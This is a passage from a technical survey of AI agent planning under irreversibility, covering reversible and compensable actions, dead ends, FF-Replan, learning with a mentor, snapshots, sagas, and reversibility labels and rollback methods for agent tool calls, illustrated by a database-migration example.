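If the agent has a plan in PDDL, ordinary software can compute this record. One backward pass through the plan produces every kernel, whether a planner or a language model wrote the plan. A designer who already uses VAL to check plans in advance can therefore build a monitor from the same files.

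Without an action model, the agent has to write the dependencies itself. Aghzal and colleagues' agents similarly wrote preconditions and effects for their PDDL plans, which the judge of each subgoal then used. But a dependency list consists largely of preconditions, and Tantakoun and colleagues found that language models are less accurate with preconditions than with effects. If the agent does not list an intact copy as a precondition of *delete*, the monitor will not check for one.

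The monitor also needs an accurate record of which facts currently hold. Wilkins avoided this problem by assuming that new information reached SIPE as ready-made logical statements. A language-model agent gets web pages and tool messages instead. If a model translates "copy OK" into "copy intact" when the copy is damaged, the monitor will miss the problem even with a perfect list of dependencies. It is safer to attach a test to each fact wherever possible, such as a program that compares the rows on the two servers. The harness can then run the test before any step that depends on the fact, without relying on the agent to check, which the online agents of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues rarely did.

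None of these studies compares otherwise identical agents with and without such a record, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Keeping the record can take little work, because it need not cover every step. For the truncated copy, one entry saying that *delete* depends on matching rows on A and B would be enough.

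## Irreversible actions and dead ends

Retrying, repairing and replanning help only if some sequence of actions still leads to the goal. An agent that has deleted the only complete copy of a database will fail even if it observes the loss accurately and replans perfectly.

### Undoing an action in one state or in all of them

An action that leads from state *s* to state *s*′ is reversible in *s* if some sequence of available actions leads from *s*′ back to *s*. In *On Reversing Actions*, Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2007) studied reversibility for whole sequences of actions and called those that an agent can't undo "committed choices".

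*Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes an action that an agent can undo in one particular state from one that it can undo in every state it can reach. An action is called universally undoable if the agent could undo it in every state, including states that can never occur, such as one where a robot is holding a glass that is also standing on the table.

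The way to undo an action may depend on the state. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, call an action uniformly reversible if one sequence undoes it in every state under consideration. Copying the database from A to B is reversible, but not uniformly:

| Servers with the data before *copy* | After *copy* | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A | A and B | Delete the data from B. |
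| A and B | A and B | Do nothing. |

Both cases end in the same state, so the agent can't tell from that state which earlier one to restore. If it always undoes a copy by deleting from B, it will sometimes destroy a copy that was there before it started. Eiter and colleagues note that undoing differs from ordinary planning because the state to return to is, in general, unknown.

The same sequence of steps can undo an action in all states only if the action's preconditions fix the value of everything that the action and the undo steps involve. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) restates this theorem from earlier work. If *copy* required B to be empty, deleting from B would always undo it. But that precondition would also block some harmless copies, as an earlier example showed.

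*Delete* is also reversible in the original PDDL model, because the agent can delete the data from A only if B also holds them, and it can then copy them back. In reality, if the copy to B was truncated, copying back restores only 60% of the rows. A proof that an action is reversible therefore depends on the accuracy of the action model, as does a proof that a plan is valid.

Requiring an agent to restore the exact state can also be stricter than necessary. If each migration adds a permanent entry to a log, no migration is reversible by that standard, even if the agent can put all the data back. Daum and colleagues call an action rectifiable if the agent can return to a state where everything that was true before is true again, even if other things have also become true. This is enough when no goal or precondition requires a fact to be false.

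### Undoing actions with uncertain outcomes

The definition above assumes that each action has one outcome. *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) extends it to actions with several possible outcomes. An action is weakly reversible if the agent has a chance of undoing each outcome, and strongly reversible if the agent is sure to eventually undo whichever outcome occurs.

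In one example, an agent airs a room by opening the door and the window. Closing the window in a draught may break it, and the agent can't repair it, so airing the room is only weakly reversible. If the door was shut to begin with, and the window can't break once the door is shut, airing the room is strongly reversible, because the agent can close the door first and then the window.

"Sure to succeed" depends on the assumption that each possible outcome will eventually occur if the agent keeps trying. For example, an agent can undo a coin toss in this sense by tossing again until the coin shows its original face. The assumption is false for a copying tool that always stops after a million rows.

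### How hard it is to check

When each action has only one possible outcome, deciding whether an agent can undo an action in every state of a given set is as hard as planning itself. Both problems are PSPACE-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. No known algorithm solves either in polynomial time.

A simple construction shows why checking can't be easier than planning. Take any planning task and add two actions:

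1. *Start* applies only in a special blank state and leads to the task's initial state.
2. *End* applies only when the goal holds and leads back to the blank state.

The agent can undo *start* only by getting from the initial state to a goal state and then using *end*. *Start* is therefore reversible exactly when the original task has a solution, so a program that could check reversibility quickly could also quickly tell whether a plan exists.

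Med, Morak and colleagues (2025), in *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility*, settled most of the corresponding questions for uncertain outcomes. A policy here is a rule that gives the next action for each state:

| Property to check | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Weak reversibility | PSPACE-complete |
| Weak reversibility with one policy for all states | PSPACE-complete |
| Strong reversibility | EXPTIME-complete |
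| Strong reversibility with one policy for all states | EXPTIME-hard, in NEXPTIME |

An EXPTIME-complete problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. The last row is still open because NEXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time by an algorithm that always guesses correctly, may be larger than EXPTIME. Finding a single policy is difficult because attempts to undo an action from two different starting states may pass through the same state. The policy chooses its next action from the current state alone, so from there it can't guarantee a return to the right starting state.

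Morak and colleagues (2026) study whether an action can be undone, based on its general description, such as the PDDL for *copy*, rather than a specific instance, such as copying between two named servers. If an arbitrary logical formula can describe the relevant states, the question is undecidable, so no program can answer it in every case. With a fixed set of objects, it is EXPSPACE-complete and may require exponential memory. Checking whether a single undo sequence works in all states is only PSPACE-complete. For this check, one instance with distinct objects is enough, so a designer who has verified such a sequence for two servers doesn't need to repeat the check for a thousand.

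These are worst-case results. Daum and colleagues turned the check into a contingent planning problem, where the planner has to find a way back without knowing the full starting state. Existing planners could often solve it on standard planning benchmarks and in a cloud management application, but some domains were too large.

### Irreversible, dead end, costly and harmful

It is easy to treat "irreversible" as another word for "dangerous", but an action can be either one without the other:

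| Example | Can restore the previous state | Can still reach the goal | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible: a traveller burns a used ticket. | no | yes | none |
| Dead end: server B locks the agent out for good before the copy. | no | no | none to the data |
| Costly: the agent copies the data over an expensive connection. | yes, apart from the fee | yes | none |
| Harmful: the agent takes a web shop offline for an hour. | yes | yes | lost orders |

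Whether a state is a dead end depends on the goal and the available actions. If the user had asked the agent to erase the database, the state in which neither server holds the data would be a success. A lockout is no longer a dead end if the agent can ask an administrator for access.

Daum and colleagues point out that only an irreversible action can lead an agent into a dead end. If the agent could undo the action, it could go back and take whatever route to the goal it had before. So if an agent's action model is right and it uses only reversible actions, it never causes a dead end itself. Daum and colleagues cite a spacecraft control system that permitted irreversible actions only to repair failures.

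The rule doesn't prevent harm. Bringing the web shop back online restores the server's state, but the shop has still lost the orders that customers placed elsewhere in the meantime. The rule would also forbid harmless actions such as burning the ticket.

### The planner that ignored probabilities

The strongest classical evidence for acting first and revising later comes from a planner called FF-Replan. In 2004, the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition tested planners on tasks with uncertain outcomes, such as a robot arm that sometimes drops a block. Most entries reasoned about the probabilities. FF-Replan removed them and won. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe how it works:

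1. It turns each action with several possible outcomes into ordinary actions with one outcome each.
2. FF, a fast classical planner, finds a plan for the simplified task.
3. FF-Replan executes the plan until the observed state differs from the predicted one.
4. It then makes a new plan from the observed state.

The version of FF-Replan that won in 2004 kept only the most likely outcome of each action. A later version turned every possible outcome into a separate action, so FF planned as if it could choose the outcome it needed. Yoon and colleagues ran both versions on the nine domains of the 2006 competition, which FF-Replan had not entered. The later version succeeded in an average of 77% of trials, compared with 54% for the official winner and 41% for the 2004 version.

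Replanning did well because most surprises in these tasks were easy to recover from. If the arm drops a block on the table, FF can plan from there. Results from 2004 show what happened when recovery was impossible. Each planner had up to 30 trials, and the table gives the number of successes:

| Problem | 2004 version | Later version | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat tyres, with roadside help | 30 | 30 | 30 |
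| Flat tyres, without roadside help | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi with a risky shortcut | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Exploding blocks | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The two tyre problems are the most informative comparison. In both, the driver chooses between a route with spare tyres and one without, and may get a flat tyre on the way. With roadside help, a flat tyre only costs extra, and FF-Replan always arrived. Without roadside help, a flat tyre with no spare is a dead end. FF-Replan failed in 23 of 30 trials of that problem, while another planner always arrived.

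However, FF-Replan didn't always lose on problems with dead ends. In the exploding blocks problem, where a block may destroy whatever it lands on, the planners that accounted for probabilities did even worse. In 2006, the later version of FF-Replan did best in three of the five domains with dead ends, which Yoon and colleagues attribute mainly to its ability to handle larger problems. Some of those tasks were also easier than they looked, because the planner could avoid dead ends without choosing its route carefully.

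### The climber on the roof

Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out when ignoring the probabilities loses information that matters. The article *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* summarises their conditions:

- There is more than one route to the goal.
- The agent's choice of action affects which route it takes.
- There is a dead end that the agent can make less likely by choosing differently, and the riskier action can also lead to the goal.

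The last condition excludes dead ends that are easy to avoid. A planner looking for a route to the goal will never choose an action that leads only to a dead end. Dead ends are harder to avoid when the action that can lead to them usually works.

Their example is a climber stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. The climber can climb down without it, with a 40% chance of a fatal fall, or call for help, in which case somebody is certain to put the ladder back. Suppose that calling and then using the ladder counts as two steps. The choice depends on how the planner removes the probabilities:

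| Simplification | Climb down alone | Call and use the ladder | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the most likely outcome | 1 | 2 | climb alone |
| Make each outcome a separate action with a cost of 1 | 1 | 2 | climb alone |
| Make each outcome a separate action with a cost of −ln *p* | 0.51 | 0 | call |

With the first simplification, the fall disappears from the model, because a safe descent has a probability of 60%. With the second, the fall is still there, but the planner treats it as a different action that it need not choose. Both versions of FF-Replan would therefore send the climber down alone:

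1. FF finds the one-step plan "climb down" and prefers it to the two-step plan.
2. The climber starts down. Nothing unexpected has happened yet, so FF-Replan has no reason to revise the plan.
3. With a probability of 60%, the climber reaches the ground, and the plan has worked.
4. With a probability of 40%, the climber falls. FF-Replan notices the unexpected state and asks FF for a new plan, but none exists.

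The climber survives 60% of the time, compared with 100% after calling for help. Faster replanning or better monitoring wouldn't change this, because the fall is the first sign that the plan was bad.

If a fall only put the climber back on the roof unhurt, climbing without the ladder would be a good choice. It would take 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, attempts on average, fewer than the two steps needed to call and use the ladder. If a fall instead added *L* steps, climbing without the ladder would take 1 + 0.4*L* steps on average and would be the better choice as long as *L* was below 2.5. FF-Replan's method suits setbacks that take few steps to recover from, but it makes the same choice when the setback is fatal.

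The third simplification gets this example right because it penalizes unlikely outcomes heavily and certain ones not at all. But it can fail too, because it looks for the single most likely path. Suppose one action has a 50% chance of reaching the goal and otherwise leads to a dead end. A second action has two good outcomes, each with a 45% chance of occurring and each certain to lead on to the goal. The second action succeeds 90% of the time, but the planner chooses the first because its best single path has a 50% chance, compared with 45% for the second.

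Yoon and colleagues suggested a more general remedy: simulate each possible action many times, with FF-Replan choosing the later steps. In 1,000 simulations, climbing alone would succeed about 600 times, and calling for help would succeed every time. A prototype did significantly better than plain FF-Replan on the 2006 exploding blocks tasks. Later planners also took dead ends into account. The one in *From FOND to Robust Probabilistic Planning* (Camacho, Muise and McIlraith, 2016) was designed to avoid dead ends where possible and maximise the probability of reaching the goal. All these methods need a model that includes the possibility of the climber falling.

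### Deleting server A before checking the copy

The database agent faces the same choice after it reads "copy OK". It can delete the data from A at once, or run *check* first, which takes one more step. Suppose 1% of copies are truncated without an error message. If the agent deletes at once, it reaches the goal 99% of the time and otherwise reaches a dead end.

FF-Replan would delete at once, even if its model included the 1% chance of losing data, because deleting at once is the shorter plan. A ReAct agent that trusts the message makes the same choice without a model. An agent that does this for 100 databases has a 63% chance of losing data at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), although each decision looks reasonable.

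The agent has one advantage over the climber. When it has to decide, the copy is already either complete or truncated, and *check* can reveal which, whereas nobody can tell in advance whether the climber will fall.

### Trial and error when the learner can't recover

Learning theory has a similar gap. Researchers judge a learning algorithm by its regret, which is how much less reward it collects than a good reference policy would have. A typical guarantee is that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero, so early mistakes matter less over time.

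Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use a problem they call "Heaven or Hell" to show why this is impossible without further assumptions. The agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it can't tell which is which.

Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0 per step and the actions are labeled at random. Whatever the agent does, it has a 50% chance of choosing wrongly. It learns which action was right after one step, but by then it can no longer change its choice. Its expected regret after *T* steps is therefore *T*/2, and the average per step stays at one half however long it continues.

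Standard guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover. Some assume that somebody periodically resets the agent, as Reflexion also requires, and others that the agent can get from any state to any other. Others avoid the problem less obviously, by comparing the agent only with what a good policy would do from the agent's current state. An agent then counts as successful if it is in Hell, where every action is equally bad, or if it does nothing after destroying a database.

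### Asking for help

An agent can learn about a fatal action without trying it by asking someone who knows. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, gave the agent a mentor who, when asked, shows what they would do in the current situation. The agent's chance of surviving the whole run is the product of its chances at each step, so a 99.9% chance per step gives only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The total risk, not just the average risk per step, therefore has to approach zero.

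The agent must also be able to apply the mentor's advice to similar situations. Let μ(*s*, *a*) be the chance that action *a* avoids catastrophe in situation *s*, and π(*s*) the mentor's action there. For some constant *L* and any two situations *s* and *s*′, the assumption is

|μ(*s*, π(*s*)) − μ(*s*, π(*s*′))| ≤ *L*‖*s* − *s*′‖.

Using the mentor's advice from a similar situation adds little risk, and the added risk grows at most in proportion to the distance between the two situations.

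Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that an agent that asks a mentor about a shrinking share of its steps can still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would never cause one. In their proof, they divide the possible situations into many small regions, and the agent can't use advice about one region to learn about the others. It can't ask about most regions, so it has to guess, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up.

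The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn by ordinary methods. The 2025 paper gives an algorithm that works roughly as follows:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. It learns from the mentor's answers to occasional random questions.
2. The agent looks for the most similar earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action.
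3. If the distance is greater than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor and does what the mentor does.
4. Otherwise, it carries out the proposed action.

The learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and the threshold limits the added risk of each one to *L*ε. The total added risk is therefore at most the number of mistakes times *L*ε, which approaches zero if ε shrinks fast enough as the run gets longer. Plaut and colleagues also proved that the agent collects nearly as much reward as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. They believe this is the first such proof for an agent that has no resets, faces an unlimited number of possible situations and can make errors it can't recover from.

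"Less and less often" can still mean very often. The bound on the number of questions grows as

*T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)),

where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps if *n* = 1, but about 530,000 if *n* = 10. This is a worst-case bound, and real situations may be more predictable, but for an agent with a complicated environment the theorem alone promises little independence.

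The assumption about similar situations is also hard to satisfy. Suppose the mentor has approved deleting the original after a copy of 990,000 rows, and the agent now has a database of 1,010,000 rows. The two cases look almost identical, but the tool truncates the larger one. Plaut and colleagues give a similar example of spots on an X-ray, where the risk might jump at a certain size. They rightly argue that a good description of the situations would place such cases far apart, but somebody would have to know about the limit to write that description. Otherwise, the agent would have to detect that the case is unfamiliar.

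The agent is also only about as safe as its mentor. If the mentor would delete A after reading "copy OK", the agent will learn to do the same. This method works because somebody else already avoids the danger, and the same is true of the action models that Stern and Juba learn from an operator's successful runs.

### Whether digital work has many dead ends

One objection is that most digital work has few true dead ends. A programmer can restore an old version of a file, a web agent can press the back button, and many servers have backups. If agents can recover from nearly every mistake, one that acts quickly and revises often should usually win, as FF-Replan did.

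The objection is probably right about most individual steps, but Daum and colleagues describe cloud operations that look routine and have irreversible side effects. Adding a second machine to a database server or changing a server's size may require a restart, which may overwrite settings that the administrator can't restore with the available commands. Whether this happens depends on the server's state, so a list of dangerous commands wouldn't be enough to predict it.

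Limited resources can also create dead ends. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016) note in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning* that dead ends are common, and often unavoidable, in planning problems where actions may fail or resources run out. An agent with a fixed budget can reach one by using too much of it on the wrong route, even if it deletes nothing. None of this shows how often agents reach dead ends in ordinary work.

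To settle the question, researchers would have to sample tasks from real deployments, because a benchmark that restarts after each failure hides the problem. They would need to measure:

- how often an agent enters a state from which its tools can't reach the goal, or can't restore something else that the user needed;
- how often a safer action was available at the time, and whether the agent could have found out that it was safer;
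- how large the losses were, compared with the time and money that the safer actions would have taken.

To test whether an action can be undone, researchers could save a snapshot before each state-changing action, run the action on a copy of the system, and have an expert or a planner try to restore the earlier state. This test would miss effects outside the copy, such as an email that somebody has already read.

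The sample would also have to be large. If 3,000 independent tasks contain no dead end, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tasks. If people review risky steps in the sampled deployments, the researchers would also have to count the actions those people stopped, or the agents would appear safer than they are.

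## Undoing what an agent has done

Whether a mistake leads to a dead end depends partly on what the designer prepared in advance. If somebody saved a full copy of server A before the agent wiped it, the agent can still recover the missing rows. Software engineers have several ways to prepare for this, but agent researchers have studied them less than they have studied memory. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks, and found more work on storing and retrieving that information than on controlling, recovering or deleting it.

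### The agent's own state and the state of the world

As an agent works, its context grows with every thought, action and observation, and its actions alter the servers, files and inboxes it works with. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) call the context the epistemic state and the outside systems the world state. Software can always undo changes to the epistemic state by cutting the context back to an earlier point, but it can undo changes to the world state only if the actions that made them are reversible.

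Rolling back only the agent's context can make matters worse. Suppose the database agent wipes server A, and the harness then restores the context to the point before the delete. The context no longer records the delete, so the agent acts as if A still holds the data. If the erased action had been a payment, the agent might pay again.

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes by their effect on the world:

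| Class | Can the agent undo it? | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | There is nothing to undo. | reading a file, querying a database |
| Reversible | Yes, exactly. | creating a file, setting a flag |
| Compensable | No, but another action makes the result acceptable. | sending an email and then a correction, booking a ticket and then cancelling it for a fee |
| Irreversible | No, or only at a prohibitive cost. | a settled payment, deleting unique data without a backup |

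The name of the first class is misleading, and "read-only" would be clearer. "Idempotent" normally means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once, which is also true of some actions that change the world, such as wiping a server.

The theory deals with users who change their minds while the agent is working. If the agent has already taken a compensable action that conflicts with the new request, even a perfect planner has to compensate for it. If the conflicting action is irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the request. Both results follow directly from the definitions. In practice, a designer can limit these problems only by changing the tools or postponing actions that are hard to undo.

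Zhai and colleagues' method looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. The agent returns to the point just before it, undoes what followed and plans again from there. In an experiment with 1,008 runs and simulated tools, this gave results about as good as starting over and wasted 14.6 times fewer completed steps. The published algorithm undoes actions in the order the agent took them, which looks wrong because an agent that created a folder and then put a file in it should normally remove the file first.

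### Snapshots and transactions

A snapshot is a copy of some part of the world, saved before an action. Restoring it returns that part to its earlier state and leaves everything else as it is. A transaction is a group of actions that the system either keeps or undoes as a whole.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built transactions into a system of agents that repair faulty cloud services. Each repair has four steps:

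1. Checkpoint: the agent records the current state and how severe the fault is.
2. Execute: it runs its repair, which can contain up to 20 commands.
3. Commit: if the system hasn't crashed and the fault is no more severe than before, the agent keeps the changes.
4. Abort: otherwise, a second agent undoes the commands, starting with the last one.

The severity of a state *s* is a weighted sum,

μ(*s*) = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|,

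where *A* is the set of active alerts, *V* the set of broken service agreements and *L* the set of unhealthy machines. A complete crash has infinite severity. In one illustration, a bad software update raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the abort returns it to 15. Since every transaction ends either no worse than it began or back where it began, the severity after any number of transactions is never above its starting level.

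This guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is that only one agent changes the system at a time. STRATUS enforces this for its own agents, but a human engineer could still change something during a repair. The second is that undoing restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS therefore blocks commands that it can't undo and makes some destructive commands recoverable, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that exact undo remains difficult for an application's own data and for interactions with outside systems.

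Even an exact undo doesn't erase what customers experienced before it. One of the example repairs shuts down every copy of a service, updates the software and starts the service again. STRATUS treats the severity during a repair as hidden, but it is hidden only from the other agents, and customers can still be affected.

Undoing failed repairs also helped the agents find better ones. With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems when it could undo a failed attempt before retrying, three when it could retry without undoing, and two when it had only one attempt. A plausible explanation is that a failed repair often leaves the system harder to fix, though the sample is small.

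The database agent's weak point would be the decision to commit. If it deletes the data from A after copying only part of it, both servers remain healthy and no alert sounds. The severity therefore stays the same, and the agent commits the delete instead of undoing it, even though the undo might have worked perfectly.

### Compensation in reverse order

An agent that books travel can't take a snapshot of an airline's booking system and restore it later. For services that belong to somebody else, engineers often use a saga, a pattern Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987. A saga divides a long job into steps and pairs each with a compensating action.

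Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapted sagas to language-model agents. In their main example, agents book a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne:

| Step | Booking | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | flight to Berlin | cancel and pay any fee |
| 2 | hotel in Berlin | cancel under the hotel's policy |
| 3 | train to Cologne | cancel under the railway's policy |
| 4 | hotel in Cologne | cancel under the hotel's policy |
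| 5 | flight home | cancel and pay any fee |

If the flight home is unavailable, the system cancels the Cologne hotel, the train, the Berlin hotel and the first flight, in that order. In general, if step *j* fails, the system runs the compensations *C*ⱼ₋₁, …, *C*₁. The agents then revise the affected part of the trip.

A cancellation needs details such as the booking reference and the deadline. SagaLLM stores these outside the agents' contexts, because language models tend to lose track of facts in long conversations.

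Compensation cancels the traveller's bookings but doesn't recover the fees. It assumes that every step has a compensating action that still works when the agent needs it. It also lacks the isolation of an ordinary database transaction, which hides unfinished changes from other users. Another traveller will find the hotel room taken until the agent cancels it. Chang and Geng's experiments tested planning, such as rearranging a Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay, so they don't show how often real cancellations succeed.

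### When the confirmation is lost

Before an agent can undo or repeat an action, it has to know whether the action happened. A payment may go through just before the connection drops, so the agent receives only an error message. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with simulated business software, running each task once normally and once with a lost confirmation.

Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the normal runs, but on the tasks they could complete normally, they coped only 46.7% of the time when the confirmation of an action was lost. When the software repeated the call, it duplicated the action in 53.3% of trials. Two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better, recovering in only about 21% to 22% of cases with simple retries.

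The best remedy was to change the tools. Software can attach a key to each request, so that a server that receives the same key twice carries out the request only once. The two newer models recovered in 33.2% of cases when only some of the servers supported this, and in 97.2% when all of them did.

Interruptions in the middle of a change were harder to recover from. On four tasks where this could happen, simple retries never succeeded. Checking the state before retrying raised the recovery rate to 25.9%, but every success came from the same task. The method failed on a Git task, for instance, because a leftover lock file blocked further work and the method had no step for removing it.

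Sah and colleagues left snapshots and sagas out of this comparison. The software could not take snapshots of remote cloud and payment services, and nobody had registered compensating actions for the tools.

### Five levels of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose that every tool call should carry a label for how well the agent can recover from it:

| Level | Name | Meaning |
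|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent. |
| R1 | Restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state. |
| R2 | Compensable | A known action gives an acceptable result at a limited, predictable cost. |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. |
| R4 | Irreversible | Nobody can take the effect back or compensate for it. |

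Exact restoration has three requirements:

1. A complete record of the earlier state exists.
2. The agent has permission to write that state back without anyone's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

They applied the levels to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. They rated 333 tools R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4.

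Many of these tools already have labels, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi translated those labels into their levels for 481 tools and found 118 disagreements. The tool's own label implied a higher level in 85 cases and a lower one in 33. Some disagreement was inevitable because the existing labels cannot express compensation.

The count of 115 irreversible tools is a rough guide at best, because the ratings behind it are uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi drafted the ratings with help from AI, and Sufi, the only reviewer, also used AI. Sufi approved 139 of the review's 148 ratings in batches after an AI system proposed them. Only 75 of the 148 matched the original rating, and 67 were higher.

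A tool's name may also not be enough to tell whether its action can be undone. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, Chromium and Firefox could restore the text, but Safari could not. None of the three restored unsaved text from a rich-text editor.

### Undoing one change and erasing another

The stronger evidence in the study comes from small experiments in which one writer followed another. An agent changed something, somebody else made a legitimate change, and then the software undid the agent's work in a simple way:

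| System | Agent's change | Later change | Result of the simple undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text file | edits a paragraph | edits another paragraph | Restoring the saved file erases the later edit. |
| Git, which tracks versions of files | commits a version | commits another version | The undo removes the later commit from the branch and keeps the agent's. |
| SQLite, a small database | creates a table | adds a row to it | Dropping the table deletes the row. |

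The other person's file stayed on disk in the Git case, but the row was gone in the SQLite case. The database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a test that compared it only with that original state would have counted the recovery as perfect.

A more careful method compares the saved version of a file with the agent's version and the current one, then removes only the agent's edit. This worked on all four test files when the agent's edit and the later one were in separate paragraphs. When both were on the same line, the software left the file unchanged, and a person would have had to decide what to keep.

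These cases show that the problem exists, but not how common it is, because Waghmare and Sufi picked them to test particular claims about recovery. The experiments also don't cover two writers changing the same data at the same time, because the later writer always finished before the undo began.

### Why nobody can undo a disclosure

Suppose the database agent sends the customer list to the wrong person. The agent may be able to delete the message and restore every file, but the recipient may already have read or copied the list. A backup can recover data the owner has lost, but it can't remove copies held by other people. Waghmare and Sufi therefore rate deliberate delivery to outsiders as R4, even if the agent can delete the stored message.

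Zhai and colleagues put sending an email in a milder class because a correction can follow. The right rating depends on what the email says. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time, but it can't undo the leak of a medical record. If the email leaks a password, the owner can change it, which prevents future misuse but doesn't reverse anything an intruder has already done.

A disclosure can also result from two calls that look harmless separately. Reading the customer list changes nothing, and neither does fetching a web page, but the web request can carry the list to an outsider. Once the agent has read any data, Waghmare and Sufi's software can raise to R4 every call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list.

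### Looking for the way back first

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an agent's tool calls can be undone before the agent makes them. Someone first assigns each tool's effects to one of five categories: another tool reverses them exactly, another tool reverses them under certain conditions, another tool partly compensates for them, they use something up permanently, or they occur outside the system. POLAR then works backwards through the proposed calls and looks for a step that would undo each one.

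Every undo step *u* gets a score φ(*u*) between 0 and 1, and the whole sequence π gets the score of its weakest step:

φ(π) = min φ(*u*).

An exact reversal can score 1. A compensation scores *w*(1 − ℓ), where *w* is the author's confidence in the entry and ℓ is the size of the loss. With full confidence, a loss of 0.1 gives a score of 0.9 and a loss of 0.3 gives 0.7. POLAR blocks the call if the score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence.

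The classical search for a reverse plan is stricter than POLAR because it must use the action model to find actions that restore the exact earlier state. POLAR relies on a person's statement that one tool undoes another, checks any listed conditions against the current state, and accepts partial remedies. It doesn't simulate the state after the call or try out the undo sequence. This avoids a potentially enormous search, but POLAR's sequence is only a hypothesis, while a classical reverse plan is proven to work within its model. Both methods are only as reliable as their descriptions of the actions.

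Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models in three simulated customer-service domains. POLAR raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. For airline bookings, the small model Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.35 to 0.46. In a shop, the larger gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21, probably because POLAR blocked returns and exchanges that customers had asked for.

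The airline gains may have little to do with finding undo sequences. In one test, Kang and colleagues allowed only exact reversals. The airline domain had none, so POLAR blocked nearly every call that would change something. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method. Task-completion scores also don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

### Rolling back the world and keeping the lesson

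Reflexion keeps a written lesson but returns to the very beginning of the task. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, let the agent return to any earlier step:

1. The software saves the environment and the agent's context before every action.
2. When a critic decides that the current attempt has gone wrong, a language model picks a saved step from before the mistake.
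3. The model writes down what the failed attempt revealed.
4. The software restores the environment and the context, and adds the notes to the agent's instructions.

The notes must leave out facts that the rollback has made false. If the database agent returns to the moment before *copy*, the notes should omit "the data are on B" but keep "the tool stops after a million rows", which is still true.

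The researchers tested the method on ALFWorld, on ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments) and on GAIA. These are the average success rates:

| Model | ReAct | Reflexion | Rollback with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.2% | 43.9% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 58.1% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 76.5% |

The method did best in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was GAIA with Qwen3.8-27B, where Reflexion scored 52.6% and the method scored 50.7%.

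Yu and colleagues also tested the two parts separately on ScienceWorld with DeepSeek-V3. ReAct solved 67.9% of the tasks, compared with 70.5% for notes alone, 69.4% for rollback alone, and 76.8% for both together. The combined gain of nearly nine points is about twice the sum of the separate gains. An agent with only notes still has to work in the state its mistake left behind, while an agent that only rolls back may repeat the mistake.

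These results support letting an act-observe-revise loop return to an earlier state, but they don't show that the loop is safe in real systems. The method assumes that software can save and restore every state, which is true of a simulated household. On GAIA, the researchers also restored the files in the agent's workspace. An agent that works with real customers can learn from failure in this way only to the extent that its snapshots can restore what its actions changed.

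### What a snapshot of server A covers

Suppose the harness saves all the data on server A just before *copy*. It stores the snapshot on a third server, where the agent can't delete it, and keeps it for 30 days. These are the results for several failures:

| Failure | Result of restoring the snapshot |
|---|---|
| The copy is truncated and the agent wipes A. | All the rows return. |
| A faulty command wipes A before the copy starts. | All the rows return. |
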